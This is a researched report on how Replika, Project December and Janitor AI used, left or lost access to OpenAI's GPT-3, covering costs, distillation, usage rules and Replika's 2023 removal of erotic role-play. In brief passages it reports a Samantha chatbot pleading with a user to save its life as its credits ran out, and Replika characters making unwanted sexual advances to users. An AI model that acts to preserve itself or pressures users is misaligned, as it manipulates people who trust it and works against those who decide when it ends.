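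In April 2026, Latitude launched Voyage, a platform on which people design their own role-playing games. Outlook Respawn's *Design Your Own World* (2026) reports that Voyage uses Google's Gemini models. Google bans sexually explicit content with few exceptions, so a scene that a player is allowed to write privately in AI Dungeon could put Latitude in breach of Google's policy if the player wrote it in Voyage.

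## Replika's move from GPT-3 to its own model, 2020–2021

Replika is a companion app whose users name an animated character, choose whether it is a friend, mentor or romantic partner, and talk to it by text or voice. Luka, a San Francisco company led by its founder Eugenia Kuyda, released the app in 2017. Luka began using GPT-3 in 2020, as AI Dungeon did, and had replaced it with its own model by the end of 2021. There is no public sign that OpenAI warned Luka or restricted its access. Luka seems to have left because of the API's cost and conditions.

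### GPT-3's part in the app

When Replika launched, Luka's staff had written most of the character's lines. In *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, a February 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kuyda said the software chose from perhaps 100,000 prewritten replies. A language model generated only about a tenth of the conversation at launch and about 90% by the time of the interview.

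GPT-3 arrived partway through this change. One developer in *using GPT-3?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, cited a talk in which Kuyda said GPT-3 wrote one in five of Replika's replies. If so, Luka could replace it without rebuilding the whole product. AI Dungeon's premium subscribers, by contrast, relied on GPT-3 for every turn of a story.

In a 2021 talk, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), Replika engineer Denis Fedorenko explained how Luka, the company behind Replika, had used GPT-3. Luka presented each conversation to the model as an unfinished script. The script began with a statement that a dialogue between two people followed, then gave the recent turns, each labelled with its speaker. It ended with the next speaker's label, and GPT-3 wrote that person's line.

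Fedorenko thought the replies were excellent, and he liked that OpenAI ran the model. But he listed three drawbacks: Luka had to pay, had no direct access to the model for experiments, and had to comply with OpenAI's terms of use.

The second drawback was only partial. OpenAI advertised in 2020 that customers could train its models on their own examples, and Latitude had a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for AI Dungeon. Luka could presumably have asked for something similar, but it could not have changed the training method or tested whether a smaller version of the same design was good enough. A fine-tuned OpenAI model also cost more to use than the standard one, about ten times as much by Kuyda's 2023 estimate.

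### OpenAI's rules on companions

Fedorenko's slides do not specify which terms troubled Luka, but a companion app had more reason to worry about them than most apps did. In September 2020, OpenAI said it considered how open-ended an app was when deciding whether to approve it, because people could more easily misuse an app that generated any text they asked for. It also said it would end access for uses that caused psychological harm or had too few safeguards. OpenAI admitted Luka to the private beta even though Replika invited people to talk about anything.

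OpenAI's written rules later became more specific. *Safety guidance*, another forum thread, quotes guidelines that prohibited "flirtatious, romantic, sexual" chatbots. Friendship bots that could discuss any topic had to meet a very high standard, such as reliably keeping the conversation to a fixed list of subjects. The thread is undated, but OpenAI stopped calling the document "Use case guidelines" in November 2021, so the wording probably dates from that year or earlier.

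Developers found these rules hard to interpret. In the same thread, an apparent OpenAI employee said that open-ended chatbots were not allowed, and a developer replied with the passage that allowed some of them. Another developer reported getting a friendship bot approved after writing fixed replies for certain topics. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a third complained that the rules had changed halfway through development and their app was no longer permitted.

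OpenAI's reasons went beyond offensive text. *Is it allowed if I use the API*, a question and answer on the forum, rules out open-ended conversational AI partly because of the risk of "people becoming attached". OpenAI tried to address this risk by limiting what a chatbot could talk about, and the quoted guidelines don't mention subscriptions, rewards or reminders to come back.

Other developers noticed that Replika seemed to be breaking these rules. The first post in the thread *using GPT-3?* called Replika's romantic companionship a "clear violation". A later post said that Replika charged for romance and had recently become more restrained, no longer telling people "I love you". If the change came while Luka was still using GPT-3, OpenAI might have asked for it. But Luka also had a commercial reason to reserve affection for paying users, and nobody in the thread mentioned a warning or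 a suspension.

*From GPT-3 to In-House Intelligence*, an entry in a user-made timeline on Time.Graphics, attributes Replika's departure from GPT-3 to OpenAI's limits on adult content. That is plausible, but neither Fedorenko's slides nor Kuyda's later account directly supports it. Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that relying on API providers was hard because their "rules can change any day", and that other companies' models were still very expensive. She also wanted Luka to set its own safeguards and to train its models on what its users liked. Even a rule that OpenAI never enforced against Replika could have made it risky to build a business on GPT-3.

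### Building the replacement

Luka needed a model that it could train in a reasonable time on limited hardware, that was at least as good as GPT-3, and that could handle Replika's traffic. Fedorenko's team started from GPT-2, as AI Dungeon had. They fine-tuned it on Twitter conversations, using the training settings from the GPT-3 paper.

Replika's developers first tried models with 117 million, 345 million and 774 million parameters. The largest was less than half a per cent of the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

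Before testing the models with users, the team compared their perplexity on sample replies. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the words people wrote, and a lower score is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Because a model can predict text well and still be a dull companion, the team also put the models into the app and compared the share of upvotes each received, presumably out of all upvotes and downvotes. Fedorenko noted that quality did not always rise in step with model size.

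The team then turned to GPT-3's past replies, which Luka had kept along with users' reactions to them. Luka could train GPT-2 on the replies users had upvoted, together with the conversation before each one. The smaller model could then learn to imitate the replies users liked best without acquiring most of GPT-3's other abilities. Training one model on another's output is now usually called distillation.

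Finally, the team trained the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. This required graphics processors with at least 32 gigabytes of memory, and the team used software to divide the work among several of them. To save money, they rented spare capacity that the cloud company could take back at short notice, so they had to adapt the training to handle interruptions.

Luka also had to run the model fast enough for Replika to handle 200 requests a second, with ten candidate replies generated for each. It stored the model's parameters at lower precision, processed requests in groups and reused earlier calculations. It adjusted the number of candidates when traffic was heavy. It also limited the length of input and output, finding that 100 tokens were enough. That is roughly 75 words, which suits a chat about someone's day but would have been too short for AI Dungeon, whose players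 expected the model to remember a long story.

At two bytes per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up about 3 gigabytes and fits on a single graphics processor. GPT-3 would take up about 350 gigabytes. Even if OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights, a company of Luka's size would have struggled to run the model at this volume.

### How good the new model was

Fedorenko concluded that Luka now had a better dialogue model than GPT-3, which it had been renting. His evidence was two bar charts of upvote shares. The first compares GPT-3 with the three smaller versions of GPT-2, on an axis marked from 65% to 83%. The second adds the models trained on upvoted replies, on an axis marked from 75% to 85%. If all the bars in the second chart fall within that range, Luka's best model beat GPT-3 by at most ten percentage points, and starting the axis at 75% would make the difference look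 larger than it was.

Time.Graphics says the share of positive ratings rose from 71% in early 2021 to 85% later that year. It credits GPT-3 with the improvement but also says Luka began moving to its own model at the end of 2020, so these figures can't show which model was better.

Luka was evaluating its own model, and the slides do not show how many votes each model received or whether the app assigned users to models at random. The comparison also favoured the new model, because Luka had trained it, but not GPT-3, on upvoted replies and then used upvotes to compare the two. The result suggests that the new model was better at writing replies Replika's users would approve of, which was what Luka wanted, but it is not evidence that the model was better in general.

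Asked in 2023 why Replika's messages were so brief, Kuyda said that Luka had trained its models "a little bit too much" on user feedback, and that people tended to reward shorter, sweeter messages. Some of the improvement in upvotes may therefore have come from making the messages shorter.

Thompson wrote in *Replika* that the app was using the 1.5-billion-parameter model in February 2022, after what he called many "silent iterations". He believed that a chatbot needed at least 100 billion parameters for informed conversation. He was not neutral, since the same page offered a discount on a rival chatbot that used GPT-3. But a small model can be pleasant to talk to and still know very little, and Thompson was judging the model's knowledge, which was a different measure from Luka's.

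### What GPT-3 would have cost

OpenAI began charging for GPT-3 on 1 October 2020. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* reported that the larger of its two standard plans cost $400 a month for 10 million tokens, plus 6 cents for every additional 1,000. Bigger customers had to negotiate, and what Luka paid isn't known. But the published price gives an idea of what moving all of Replika's conversations to GPT-3 would have cost.

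Fedorenko said Replika's traffic was more than 10 million messages a day. The estimate below assumes exactly 10 million, each needing one reply from the largest version of GPT-3. The input is 100 tokens long, including instructions and recent conversation, and OpenAI charges for it once per message. GPT-3 writes ten candidate replies of 20 tokens each, or about 15 words. OpenAI charges 6 cents per 1,000 tokens for both input and output, with no discount.

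Each message then uses 100 + 10 × 20 = 300 tokens and costs 1.8 cents. Ten million messages cost $180,000 a day, or about $66 million a year. The 10 million tokens included in the monthly fee would have run out in less than five minutes.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Tokens per message | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | $180,000 | $66 million |
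| One candidate instead of ten | 120 | $72,000 | $26 million |
| GPT-3 writes one reply in five | 300 | $36,000 | $13 million |
| One reply in five, one candidate | 120 | $14,400 | $5 million |
| Every candidate is 100 tokens long | 1,100 | $660,000 | $241 million |
| 200 requests a second, all day | 300 | $311,000 | $114 million |

The last row is probably too high. Ten million messages a day average 116 a second, so the figure of 200 more likely describes busy hours. The rows in which GPT-3 writes one reply in five are closest to how Luka reportedly used it.

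Kuyda said on the podcast *Conceivable with Noor* that Luka made over $30 million in revenue in 2022. She told The Cognitive Revolution that the company had raised only $11 million from investors, years earlier, and had funded itself since. At list prices, using GPT-3 for every reply would have cost about twice the 2022 revenue. Using it for one reply in five, with ten candidates per reply, would have cost more per year than Luka had ever raised. A discount or one of OpenAI's smaller models would have lowered the bill, but price alone could have been enough to make Luka leave. Luka has not published what it spent on its own engineers and hardware, so it is unclear how much it saved.

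The people most attached to their characters would have been the most expensive to serve. Kuyda said in 2023 that people who used Replika on a given day sent an average of 100 messages. At 1.8 cents per message, a user who sent that many every day would cost $657 a year, while a subscription cost about $70. If GPT-3 wrote only a fifth of the replies, the cost would still be $131. OpenAI's prices therefore discouraged long conversations more than its rules did. On its own hardware, Luka could handle more messages at a much lower added cost, at least until it needed more processors.

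Kuyda said she was not proud of the 100-message average and that Luka did not try to increase it. After 50 messages, a character would become tired and stop earning points in the app, but the user could keep talking. Luka introduced this mild limit without any known demand from OpenAI, though it may have saved some computing costs.

OpenAI cut its prices in 2022, as The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* reported, but Luka already had its own model by then. The cut would have lowered the main estimate to about $60,000 a day, and prices have dropped much further since.

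### Whether Luka could train on GPT-3's replies

Luka had used OpenAI's product to build a replacement for it. OpenAI's terms that took effect in March 2023 barred customers from using the output of its services "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The business terms that followed in August kept the ban. They made exceptions for models that classify or organise data and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models, but neither exception covers a model that writes replies for a companion app.

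It is unclear whether the terms Luka accepted in 2020 contained a similar clause. Even under the 2023 wording, Luka could have argued that it was not competing with OpenAI, because it used the model in its own app, did not sell access to other developers, and OpenAI had no companion product. But the model replaced a service Luka had been paying OpenAI for, and OpenAI could reasonably have called that competition. Fedorenko described the method in a public talk, which suggests he did not expect trouble, and OpenAI is not known to have objected.

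OpenAI could have done little about it afterwards except sue Luka. Closing Luka's account would have stopped it from collecting new GPT-3 replies, but the new model would have kept what it had learned from the old ones.

### The removal of erotic role-play in February 2023

Replika is best known for what happened at the start of February 2023, more than a year after this move, when characters that had taken part in sexual role-play abruptly began changing the subject. The timing suggests that OpenAI was not responsible, although two sources link Replika to OpenAI's models. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* described Replika as "based on ChatGPT". Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kuyda for The Cognitive Revolution, had asked his own Replika whether OpenAI powered it, and it had answered yes. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of which model it runs on, because it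 generates a likely reply and may have no information about the model.

The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* mentioned Replika's earlier use of GPT-3, and an update to the article said that the app now ran on a GPT-2 model with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Luka itself made the change to role-play, and the outside pressure on record came from a regulator.

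On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cited press reports of tests that journalists or others had run on Replika. In a later decision, the Garante said it had seen concrete risks to minors, partly because Replika gave replies unsuitable for children and vulnerable people. The app asked for a name, email address and gender but had no way of checking age.

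The order took effect immediately, according to JD Supra's *Italy Garante restricts personal data*. DeepLearning.AI's *Hot Bot Turns Cold* says that Luka had until 23 February to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million. The order was temporary and covered only data from Italy. Luka could have blocked Italian users and left erotic role-play in place elsewhere, but it restricted the feature for everyone.

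Luka gave no warning. About a week after the first complaints, the administrator of a Facebook group for Replika users said the company had confirmed the end of erotic chat. Some subscribers reported getting refunds.

Many users reacted as if they had lost someone. One wrote on Reddit that sexual conversations with Replika had helped them feel vulnerable again without the pressure of another person's reactions, and that the change had badly affected their mental health. Others said that their companions had been "lobotomized". A moderator of the Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources. One-star reviews lowered the app's Google Play rating to 3.3 in the region where PC Gamer's writer was based. Like AI Dungeon's filter, the new filter produced false positives, and some users said that it interrupted affectionate conversations that were not sexual. Luka told PC Gamer that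 it had found several bugs in the filter and fixed them quickly.

Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that Luka had never set out to make a sexual product. The company had considered stopping sexual conversations around 2018, but let them continue after hearing from people who were disabled, bereaved or unhappy in their relationships. By 2023, models were generating most of the conversation, and Luka found it harder to control what they wrote. She said the company now wanted to keep Replika roughly PG-13, with romance but no explicit sex. It had accepted a small drop in revenue as a result.

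Users found this hard to reconcile with Luka's advertising, which had promised "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay" only a few months before the company removed the feature. A representative told PC Gamer that one poorly executed advertisement had focused on romance and had run for less than two weeks. PC Gamer's writer had seen several such advertisements and thought the statement played down the campaign. In January, Vice had reported that some characters were making unwanted sexual advances to users.

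Kuyda denied that the change had anything to do with the Italian order and said the filters had been in development long before it. This may be partly true, since a filter for millions of users would take time to prepare. But the order came in the same few days and dealt with the same content, and Luka had a reason not to admit that a regulator had forced the change. The order may have affected when Luka switched the filters on, even if it had planned them earlier.

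There is less reason to suspect OpenAI. When Labenz suggested that Apple or OpenAI might have pressured the company, Kuyda replied, "No one pressured us at all, at all." She had said a week earlier that Replika relied mostly on its own models and that its safety filters were stricter than OpenAI's. But Luka was offering GPT-3 again at the time, as an option for some new users, so it might have wanted the app to look acceptable to OpenAI. That would not explain why it also filtered its own models.

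In late March 2023, Luka let users who had joined before February return to the earlier version of the app. After Luka moved Replika to its own model, OpenAI could no longer take the feature away from users, but Luka still could.

### Replika's models since 2023

At the time of the controversy, Luka was preparing to move to larger models. Kuyda said free users would get a model with 6 billion parameters and later one with 20 billion, while subscribers would get one with 175 billion. Luka was fine-tuning models that others had trained and planned to replace them with its own models of similar sizes. It was also testing the GPT-3 option with new users, and Kuyda expected to offer it to everyone within a week or two. People could switch between GPT-3 and Luka's model, so the app did not depend on GPT-3.

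Less is known about Replika's suppliers after that. Most of the later official information comes from Italy, where the Garante fined Luka €5 million in a decision of 10 April 2025. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, the Garante found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its use of personal data until the order of February 2023, and that its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka challenged the decision in court.

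In its press release on the fine, the Garante also announced a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika. Because Luka had trained models on its users' conversations and reactions, it had to answer many questions that OpenAI would have had to answer if Luka had remained only its customer.

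## Project December and the end of its GPT-3 access, 2021

Project December is a website where people pay to exchange text messages with artificial characters. Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, released it in September 2020 and soon connected it to GPT-3. OpenAI ended his access a year later, after he refused to monitor his users' conversations. Latitude had changed its game to keep GPT-3, and Luka had stopped using it once it had a replacement it preferred, but Rohrer lost access without having an equally good model to switch to.

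Rohrer wrote the site on a laptop in August 2020 while his family moved between rented homes to escape wildfire smoke in California, according to Jason Fagone's *The Jessica Simulation* (2021), a long story in the San Francisco Chronicle. He called the site his "vacation project" in *Project December is out now* (2020), a thread on the forum for one of his games, where he posted as jasonrohrer. He started with GPT-2, and then a Twitter follower sent him a login for GPT-3's private beta. He wasn't supposed to have the login, so he seems to have offered GPT-3 to paying customers without the approval that OpenAI then required.

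The main built-in character was Samantha, a warm companion modelled on the AI assistant in the film *Her*. Others included C41N, a machine that regarded humans as cockroaches, and an imitation of Shakespeare. Customers could also write their own characters, and one customer made about 125.

### Turning text completion into conversation

The longer GPT-3 continued a piece of text, the further it drifted off topic. In a 2021 interview on the CodeNewbie podcast, Rohrer gave the example of a banana cream pie recipe that ends with instructions to grind up a mouse. He found that the text stayed on topic if a person typed something every couple of sentences, so he built the site around short exchanges and, like Luka, presented each conversation to the model as an unfinished script.

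1. The customer wrote a paragraph describing the character and the situation, plus a sample line in the character's voice.
2. The customer typed a message, and the site added it to this text.
3. The site sent the text to the model, which wrote what came next.
4. Rohrer's code removed anything the model had written on the customer's behalf. It also prevented replies that exactly repeated the character's last line or the customer's.
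5. The reply appeared on the screen and became part of the text for the next turn.

Once the text grew too long for the model to accept, the site had to leave out some of the history, so a character could forget the customer's name within ten minutes.

Rohrer also had to decide how predictable the characters should be. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how the software chooses among them. At zero it always picks the most likely word, while at one it picks words in proportion to their probabilities. Rohrer set it to one, so a customer who entered the same description twice would get two different conversations, and perhaps two different personalities.

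An account cost $5 and came with 1,000 credits. The customer assigned some of them to a character at the start and could not add more later. A short reply used about one credit with GPT-2 and six with GPT-3, so 100 credits lasted for about 100 replies with GPT-2 or 16 with GPT-3. As the credits ran out, static covered the character's words, and the site announced the character's death and erased the character's memory of the conversation.

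Rohrer introduced this scheme to control his costs. He knew that AI Dungeon's creator had faced computing bills of $20,000 a month when the game was free, and Rohrer would have needed 4,000 new accounts a month to cover such a bill. Six credits brought in 3 cents, which would buy 500 tokens at GPT-3's list price. Rohrer said the conversation history he had to resend could run to thousands of words, so at that price he would have lost money on the later replies in a long conversation.

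The scheme also made Project December less engagement-driven than most companion apps. Customers could buy more credits, but they couldn't use them to keep an existing character alive. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* argues that Project December encourages reflection, unlike most digital games, which encourage immersion. One customer was still disturbed when his Samantha ran out of credits and the model wrote pleas for him to save its life, although he hadn't liked the character.

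### Joshua Barbeau's simulation of his fiancée

That customer was Joshua Barbeau, a 33-year-old freelance writer in Ontario who lived with anxiety and depression. His fiancée, Jessica Pereira, had died of a liver disease in 2012, at 23. At about three in the morning on 24 September 2020, he used Project December to simulate her. He chose a few of her old messages and spent an hour on the description, which said the conversation was between "grief-stricken Joshua and Jessica's ghost". He assigned the character 1,000 credits, about $5, and selected GPT-3.

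The first conversation lasted ten hours, including breaks for sleep, and used 45% of the credits. Barbeau began by telling the character that it was a computer simulation, but soon stopped mentioning it. The replies had some of Pereira's humour and her habit of following a serious remark with a joke. They also contained mistakes, such as calling her sister "our daughter". Barbeau cried as he told the character about events Pereira had missed, including her father's death.

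He rationed the remaining credits because he didn't want to watch a character with her name die on his screen. By March 2021 he still had about a third of them. He felt calmer and less guilty about being alive, which he attributed partly to the simulation. IFLScience's *Project December* quotes him as saying that it had brought him closer to her memory and he had no need to do it again. His experience is encouraging, but it is one person's account. Another customer who tried to simulate a dead relative reported less impressive replies.

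Pereira's family learned of the simulation only when the Chronicle asked Barbeau for an interview. They were glad if it comforted him, though her mother did not want to talk to it. Her sister Amanda doubted that it was a healthy way to cope and asked whether he would have to grieve all over again if the AI became unavailable.

### OpenAI's three conditions

An OpenAI spokesperson declined to make anyone available for the Chronicle's story, so someone at the company presumably knew about Project December before the story ran. The story brought the site far more attention, and Rohrer asked OpenAI to raise his usage limit. Within days of publication, OpenAI told him it was worried that people could train their characters to be racist or overtly sexual, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), which draws on Rohrer's interview with The Register,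 a technology news site.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead* lists the conditions OpenAI set for continued access:

- Rohrer had to stop customers from creating their own characters.
- He had to filter out sensitive topics.
- He had to install a tool that monitored conversations for toxic language.

In its email, OpenAI acknowledged that some users had found value in the site and offered to help Rohrer bring it into line with company policies. It also said the product broke its guidelines in "numerous ways".

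Rohrer's best-documented objection was to monitoring. He told CodeNewbie that OpenAI wanted him to record every conversation and flag some of them, which he considered a gross violation of his users' privacy. He normally could not see their chats.

He opposed the filter mainly on practical grounds. He argued that a program would need a comprehensive understanding of language to judge whether text was safe, and that the only system with that understanding was GPT-3, which OpenAI itself considered unsafe. AI Dungeon's filter flagged a mention of an eight-year-old laptop, which supports part of his argument. But a filter can be useful without understanding everything, and OpenAI had by then required Latitude to use one of its own.

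Futurism reports that Rohrer refused OpenAI's terms but does not give his specific response to the condition on custom characters. He would have found that condition hard to accept, because he had decided early on to let customers run their own experiments. Without custom characters, the site would have been a small collection of characters he had written himself.

Later writers have tended to link the decision to simulations of dead people. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025), a paper on AI versions of dead people, attributes it to OpenAI's concern about chatbots that mimic real people without their consent. The Algorithmic Bridge similarly guesses that OpenAI wanted to end custom characters to prevent more simulations like Barbeau's. That may have been part of the reason, but the quoted email and the concerns Futurism reports are much broader. Samantha was already a problem under OpenAI's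 2021 rules against flirtatious chatbots, since The Register found that the character could be overtly sexual.

The Algorithmic Bridge also complains that OpenAI let Project December launch and then ended it "without a second thought". This is unfair because the project used a borrowed login. Rohrer himself said it had been possible only because OpenAI hadn't noticed it.

### When the access ended

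| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early September 2020 | Rohrer releases Project December |
| 24 September 2020 | Barbeau creates his simulation |
| 23 July 2021 | The Chronicle publishes its story |
| Between 23 July and 1 September 2021 | OpenAI warns Rohrer and sets its conditions |
| 1 September 2021 | Rohrer posts OpenAI's termination email on Twitter |
| About 2 September 2021 | OpenAI is due to end his access at 10 am |
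| 11 September 2021 | Rohrer says that he can no longer reach Samantha at all |

Futurism dates the Chronicle story to July 2020, before the site existed. The date in the table comes from Fagone's *The Simulation of Jessica* (2021), an annotated version of the story's final chapter.

The date the access ended is less certain. Gadgets 360 (2021) reproduces Rohrer's tweet of 1 September announcing "Samantha's death sentence". In a conversation with the character that he posted, Rohrer said he had received the email that day and that OpenAI would shut Samantha down "permanently, tomorrow at 10am". If he wrote this on the day of the tweet, the deadline was 2 September. He had about a day's notice of the termination, though he already knew refusing the conditions put the site at risk.

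The Algorithmic Bridge says that Samantha "died" on 11 September. Rohrer may have kept the character going for a few days through somebody else's account, which would explain both dates, but neither he nor OpenAI has said so publicly. On 11 September he tweeted that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any matching accounts. He is the only source for this claim. If OpenAI did search for the name without checking the results, it would also have closed the accounts of people writing about a different Samantha.

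OpenAI told Rohrer that the cut-off was permanent, and there is no sign that the company ever reversed its decision. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* calls the cut-off temporary, which is probably a mistake.

### Whether a private conversation needs a supervisor

Rohrer told The Register that his customers were consenting adults who could talk to an AI for their own purposes. He called talking to an AI "the most private conversation you can have", because no other person was involved who could judge the user. On CodeNewbie, he said it was ridiculous for a company to act as "morality police" over what people typed into their own computers.

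His argument is strong against having people read the conversations. Barbeau told the simulation things he had struggled to tell his friends, and he might not have if he had expected Rohrer to read them. AI Dungeon's players had objected to this kind of reading a few months earlier. But the conversations were less private than Rohrer implied. Every message to a GPT-3 character passed through OpenAI's servers, and if his claim about the name search is true, OpenAI could search the messages without his help. The site also kept the last 200 words of Barbeau's latest chat, which Rohrer retrieved with Barbeau's permission so that the Chronicle could check the transcript.

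Pereira was also, in a sense, involved. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026), a study of services that represent the dead, found no public evidence that she had agreed to be simulated. Barbeau had her messages and knew her well, but his closeness to her did not settle whether he had the right to create new statements in her name. Monitoring for toxic language would have flagged little of his affectionate conversation, and only the ban on custom characters would have prevented the simulation.

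OpenAI later required products that simulate another person to have that person's consent "or be clearly labeled" as simulated or parody, with an exception for historical public figures, according to the University of Bergen's *Bringing back and passing on*. The article interprets this as a ban on simulating the dead, who cannot consent, but the wording would allow a clearly labeled simulation. Rohrer was willing to provide a label, saying that people should know throughout that they were talking to a simulation.

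OpenAI gave no public explanation in 2021, so most of the information about its reasons comes from Rohrer. He said the company worried that a depressed person might ask a character whether to kill themselves and be told to go ahead, or that a voter might ask which candidate to choose. He found the voting example silly. The suicide example deserved a better answer than he gave, because his customers included people in mourning and he let them create characters with any temperament, including cruel ones.

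A developer who never sees the conversations may not find out that users are in trouble. Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* describes how Luke Whiting and a friend built a small chatbot for entertainment, then shut it down after noticing from the messages that some users were close to homelessness or thinking about harming themselves, and that a few chatted incessantly. Rohrer could not have checked for such problems in the same way without giving up the privacy he was defending. But he could have used software that showed a crisis line when it detected talk of suicide and kept no record of the conversation. This would have missed some people, but it would have addressed OpenAI's most serious example without anyone reading the chats.

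OpenAI's decision to withdraw the model carried its own risk. About six weeks earlier, the Chronicle had published Amanda Pereira's question about what would happen if the AI became unavailable. Barbeau had largely finished with his simulation by the time of the withdrawal, but any customer who still depended on a GPT-3 character had at most a day or so to say goodbye, and only if they followed Rohrer on Twitter or heard the news some other way.

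The Next Web's *I can't believe I have to say this* (2021) defended the decision, calling Project December a "silly little snake oil project" that OpenAI had no duty to support. The columnist did not object to people finding comfort in a chatbot, and compared it with a Ouija board. The columnist argued that the harm came from experts who told the public that such programs were nearly sentient, because people who believed them would be easier to fool about other AI products, such as supposedly self-driving cars.

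Rohrer had invited this criticism by telling The Register that with Samantha, humanity was as close to a sentient machine as it had ever been. He was more careful on CodeNewbie, where he compared the model's output to magnetic poetry and said it was probably "just a trick". But the columnist's complaint was about publicity, and none of OpenAI's conditions would have stopped Rohrer from making such claims. The complaint gives OpenAI a reason to dissociate itself from the site, but it is not evidence that anyone needed to monitor the conversations.

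### Project December after GPT-3

Rohrer could keep the site open because it had never run on GPT-3 alone. Customers had been able to choose GPT-2 from early on, and by the summer of 2021 he had also connected GPT-J, an open-source model from the research group EleutherAI. Futurism reports that Samantha kept running on weaker models until Rohrer decided to end the character. The site evidently stayed open after that.

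*The Making of Digital Ghosts* says that Project December now has "its own models", which it doesn't name, and still charges a small fee to simulate the dead. Rohrer is unlikely to have trained a large model from scratch by himself, so they may be open-weight models that he has adapted or simply runs himself. His personal website, last updated in December 2024, lists Project December as "Available now". It is uncertain whether the service still accepts customers in late 2026.

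OpenAI could take away Rohrer's best model at a day's notice, but it could not make him accept its conditions, partly because he had little to lose. He had been making games since 2004 and had written the site as a break from them. Latitude had staff to pay and subscribers who expected GPT-3, so it could not have abandoned its main product over a principle as easily.

Complying would also have been harder for Rohrer than for a company, which can assign an employee to deal with flagged conversations. He would have had to read them himself or pay someone out of the revenue from $5 accounts. He had little bargaining power. OpenAI terminated his access about two weeks after it had agreed to the rerouting arrangement with Latitude, whose game had given it useful publicity. OpenAI had much less reason to compromise with one man whose fees were probably small, although Latitude's size was not the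 only difference, since it had already accepted a filter and human review.

Rohrer's wife had thought of simulating the dead about a month before he heard what Barbeau had done. She kept the idea from him because she thought selling it would exploit people's grief. Barbeau's simulation was one customer's experiment on a site for talking to all kinds of characters. Rohrer's website now advertises Project December with the words "Simulate the dead", and OpenAI has no contract with him that would let it object.

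## Janitor AI and end users who brought their own API accounts, 2023

Janitor AI is a website for role-playing with AI characters, often in sexually explicit stories. In the summer of 2023, the site supplied the characters and the chat window, and many users connected their own OpenAI accounts to generate the replies. OpenAI sent the site a cease-and-desist letter in July and closed some of the users' accounts. OpenAI had earlier cut off all of Project December's customers from GPT-3 by ending one man's access, but Janitor AI's users had separate accounts and could open new ones.

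### Who held the account

The site's founder, Jan Zoltkowski, had been a keen user of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, until it tightened its filters and blocked erotica. Forbes Croatia's *Kako su trojica mladića izgradila najveću AI platformu za romantične fantazije* reports that he wrote the first version of an alternative in three weeks, with help from AI. Users then created the characters. By July 2023 there were more than 40,000, according to Know Your Meme's *Janitor AI*, and one of them, "Pervy Gamer", had been used in over 270,000 chats.

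To talk to a character, a user could open a developer account with OpenAI, copy the account's API key and paste it into Janitor AI's settings. Each message went to OpenAI under the user's key, along with the character's description and the story so far, and OpenAI charged the user for the text. By opening the account, the user had also accepted OpenAI's terms and taken on a developer's legal duties, even though they had not built an app.

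| | Ordinary companion app | Janitor AI with a user's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Has the contract with the provider | Developer | End user |
| Pays the provider | Developer | End user |
| Controls the interface and hidden instructions | Developer | Janitor AI |
| Loses the model if the provider closes the account | Every end user | One end user |

OpenAI charged these users as much as 12 cents for 750 words of output, according to Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends* (2023). At that price, 100 replies of 150 words each would cost $2.40, plus the charge for the text sent to the model. Janitor AI paid none of this, so it could let people talk for as long as they could afford.

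It is unclear whether the site also had its own access to OpenAI's model at first. Semafor describes users' accounts as a workaround that people adopted after OpenAI cut Janitor AI off. Zoltkowski, however, wrote in *How I Stopped Worrying and Learned to Love the Bots*, a late-2025 opinion piece for The Information, that OpenAI objected because people were already using its model with the site. Both versions could be right if Janitor AI offered its own connection at launch and users' keys as an alternative, but that is a guess.

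### Three million users in a summer

Janitor AI's founder, Zoltkowski, told Semafor that the app launched on 1 June 2023, reached a million users in 17 days and had about 3 million by September. He said users had exchanged 2.5 billion messages, which is more than 800 per user in under four months. He was trying to raise money when he gave these figures.

Other sources give different launch dates. Know Your Meme gives 6 June. Forbes Croatia says Zoltkowski announced the site on Reddit on 16 June and had a million users 21 days later, which would be 7 July. But PiunikaWeb (2023) wrote about the site on 12 June, and Know Your Meme records that the site claimed a million users before the end of June. The Reddit post was probably an advertisement for a site that was already open.

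Janitor AI was expensive to run even though its users paid for the model. Zoltkowski told Forbes that Cloudflare, a company that hosts and protects websites, had billed the site $180,000. In late June the site had a little over 3,000 backers on the fundraising platform Ko-fi, where it introduced a $10 monthly subscription for extra features. If every backer had subscribed, it would have taken about six months to cover the Cloudflare bill.

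### The cease-and-desist letter

The text of OpenAI's cease-and-desist letter to Janitor AI is not public. Semafor dated the letter to July but did not quote it, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Semafor's request for comment. Zoltkowski wrote that he received it because people were generating "romantic content" with OpenAI's model through his site. It is unknown whether OpenAI wanted him to filter that content, remove the option of connecting an OpenAI account or close the site.

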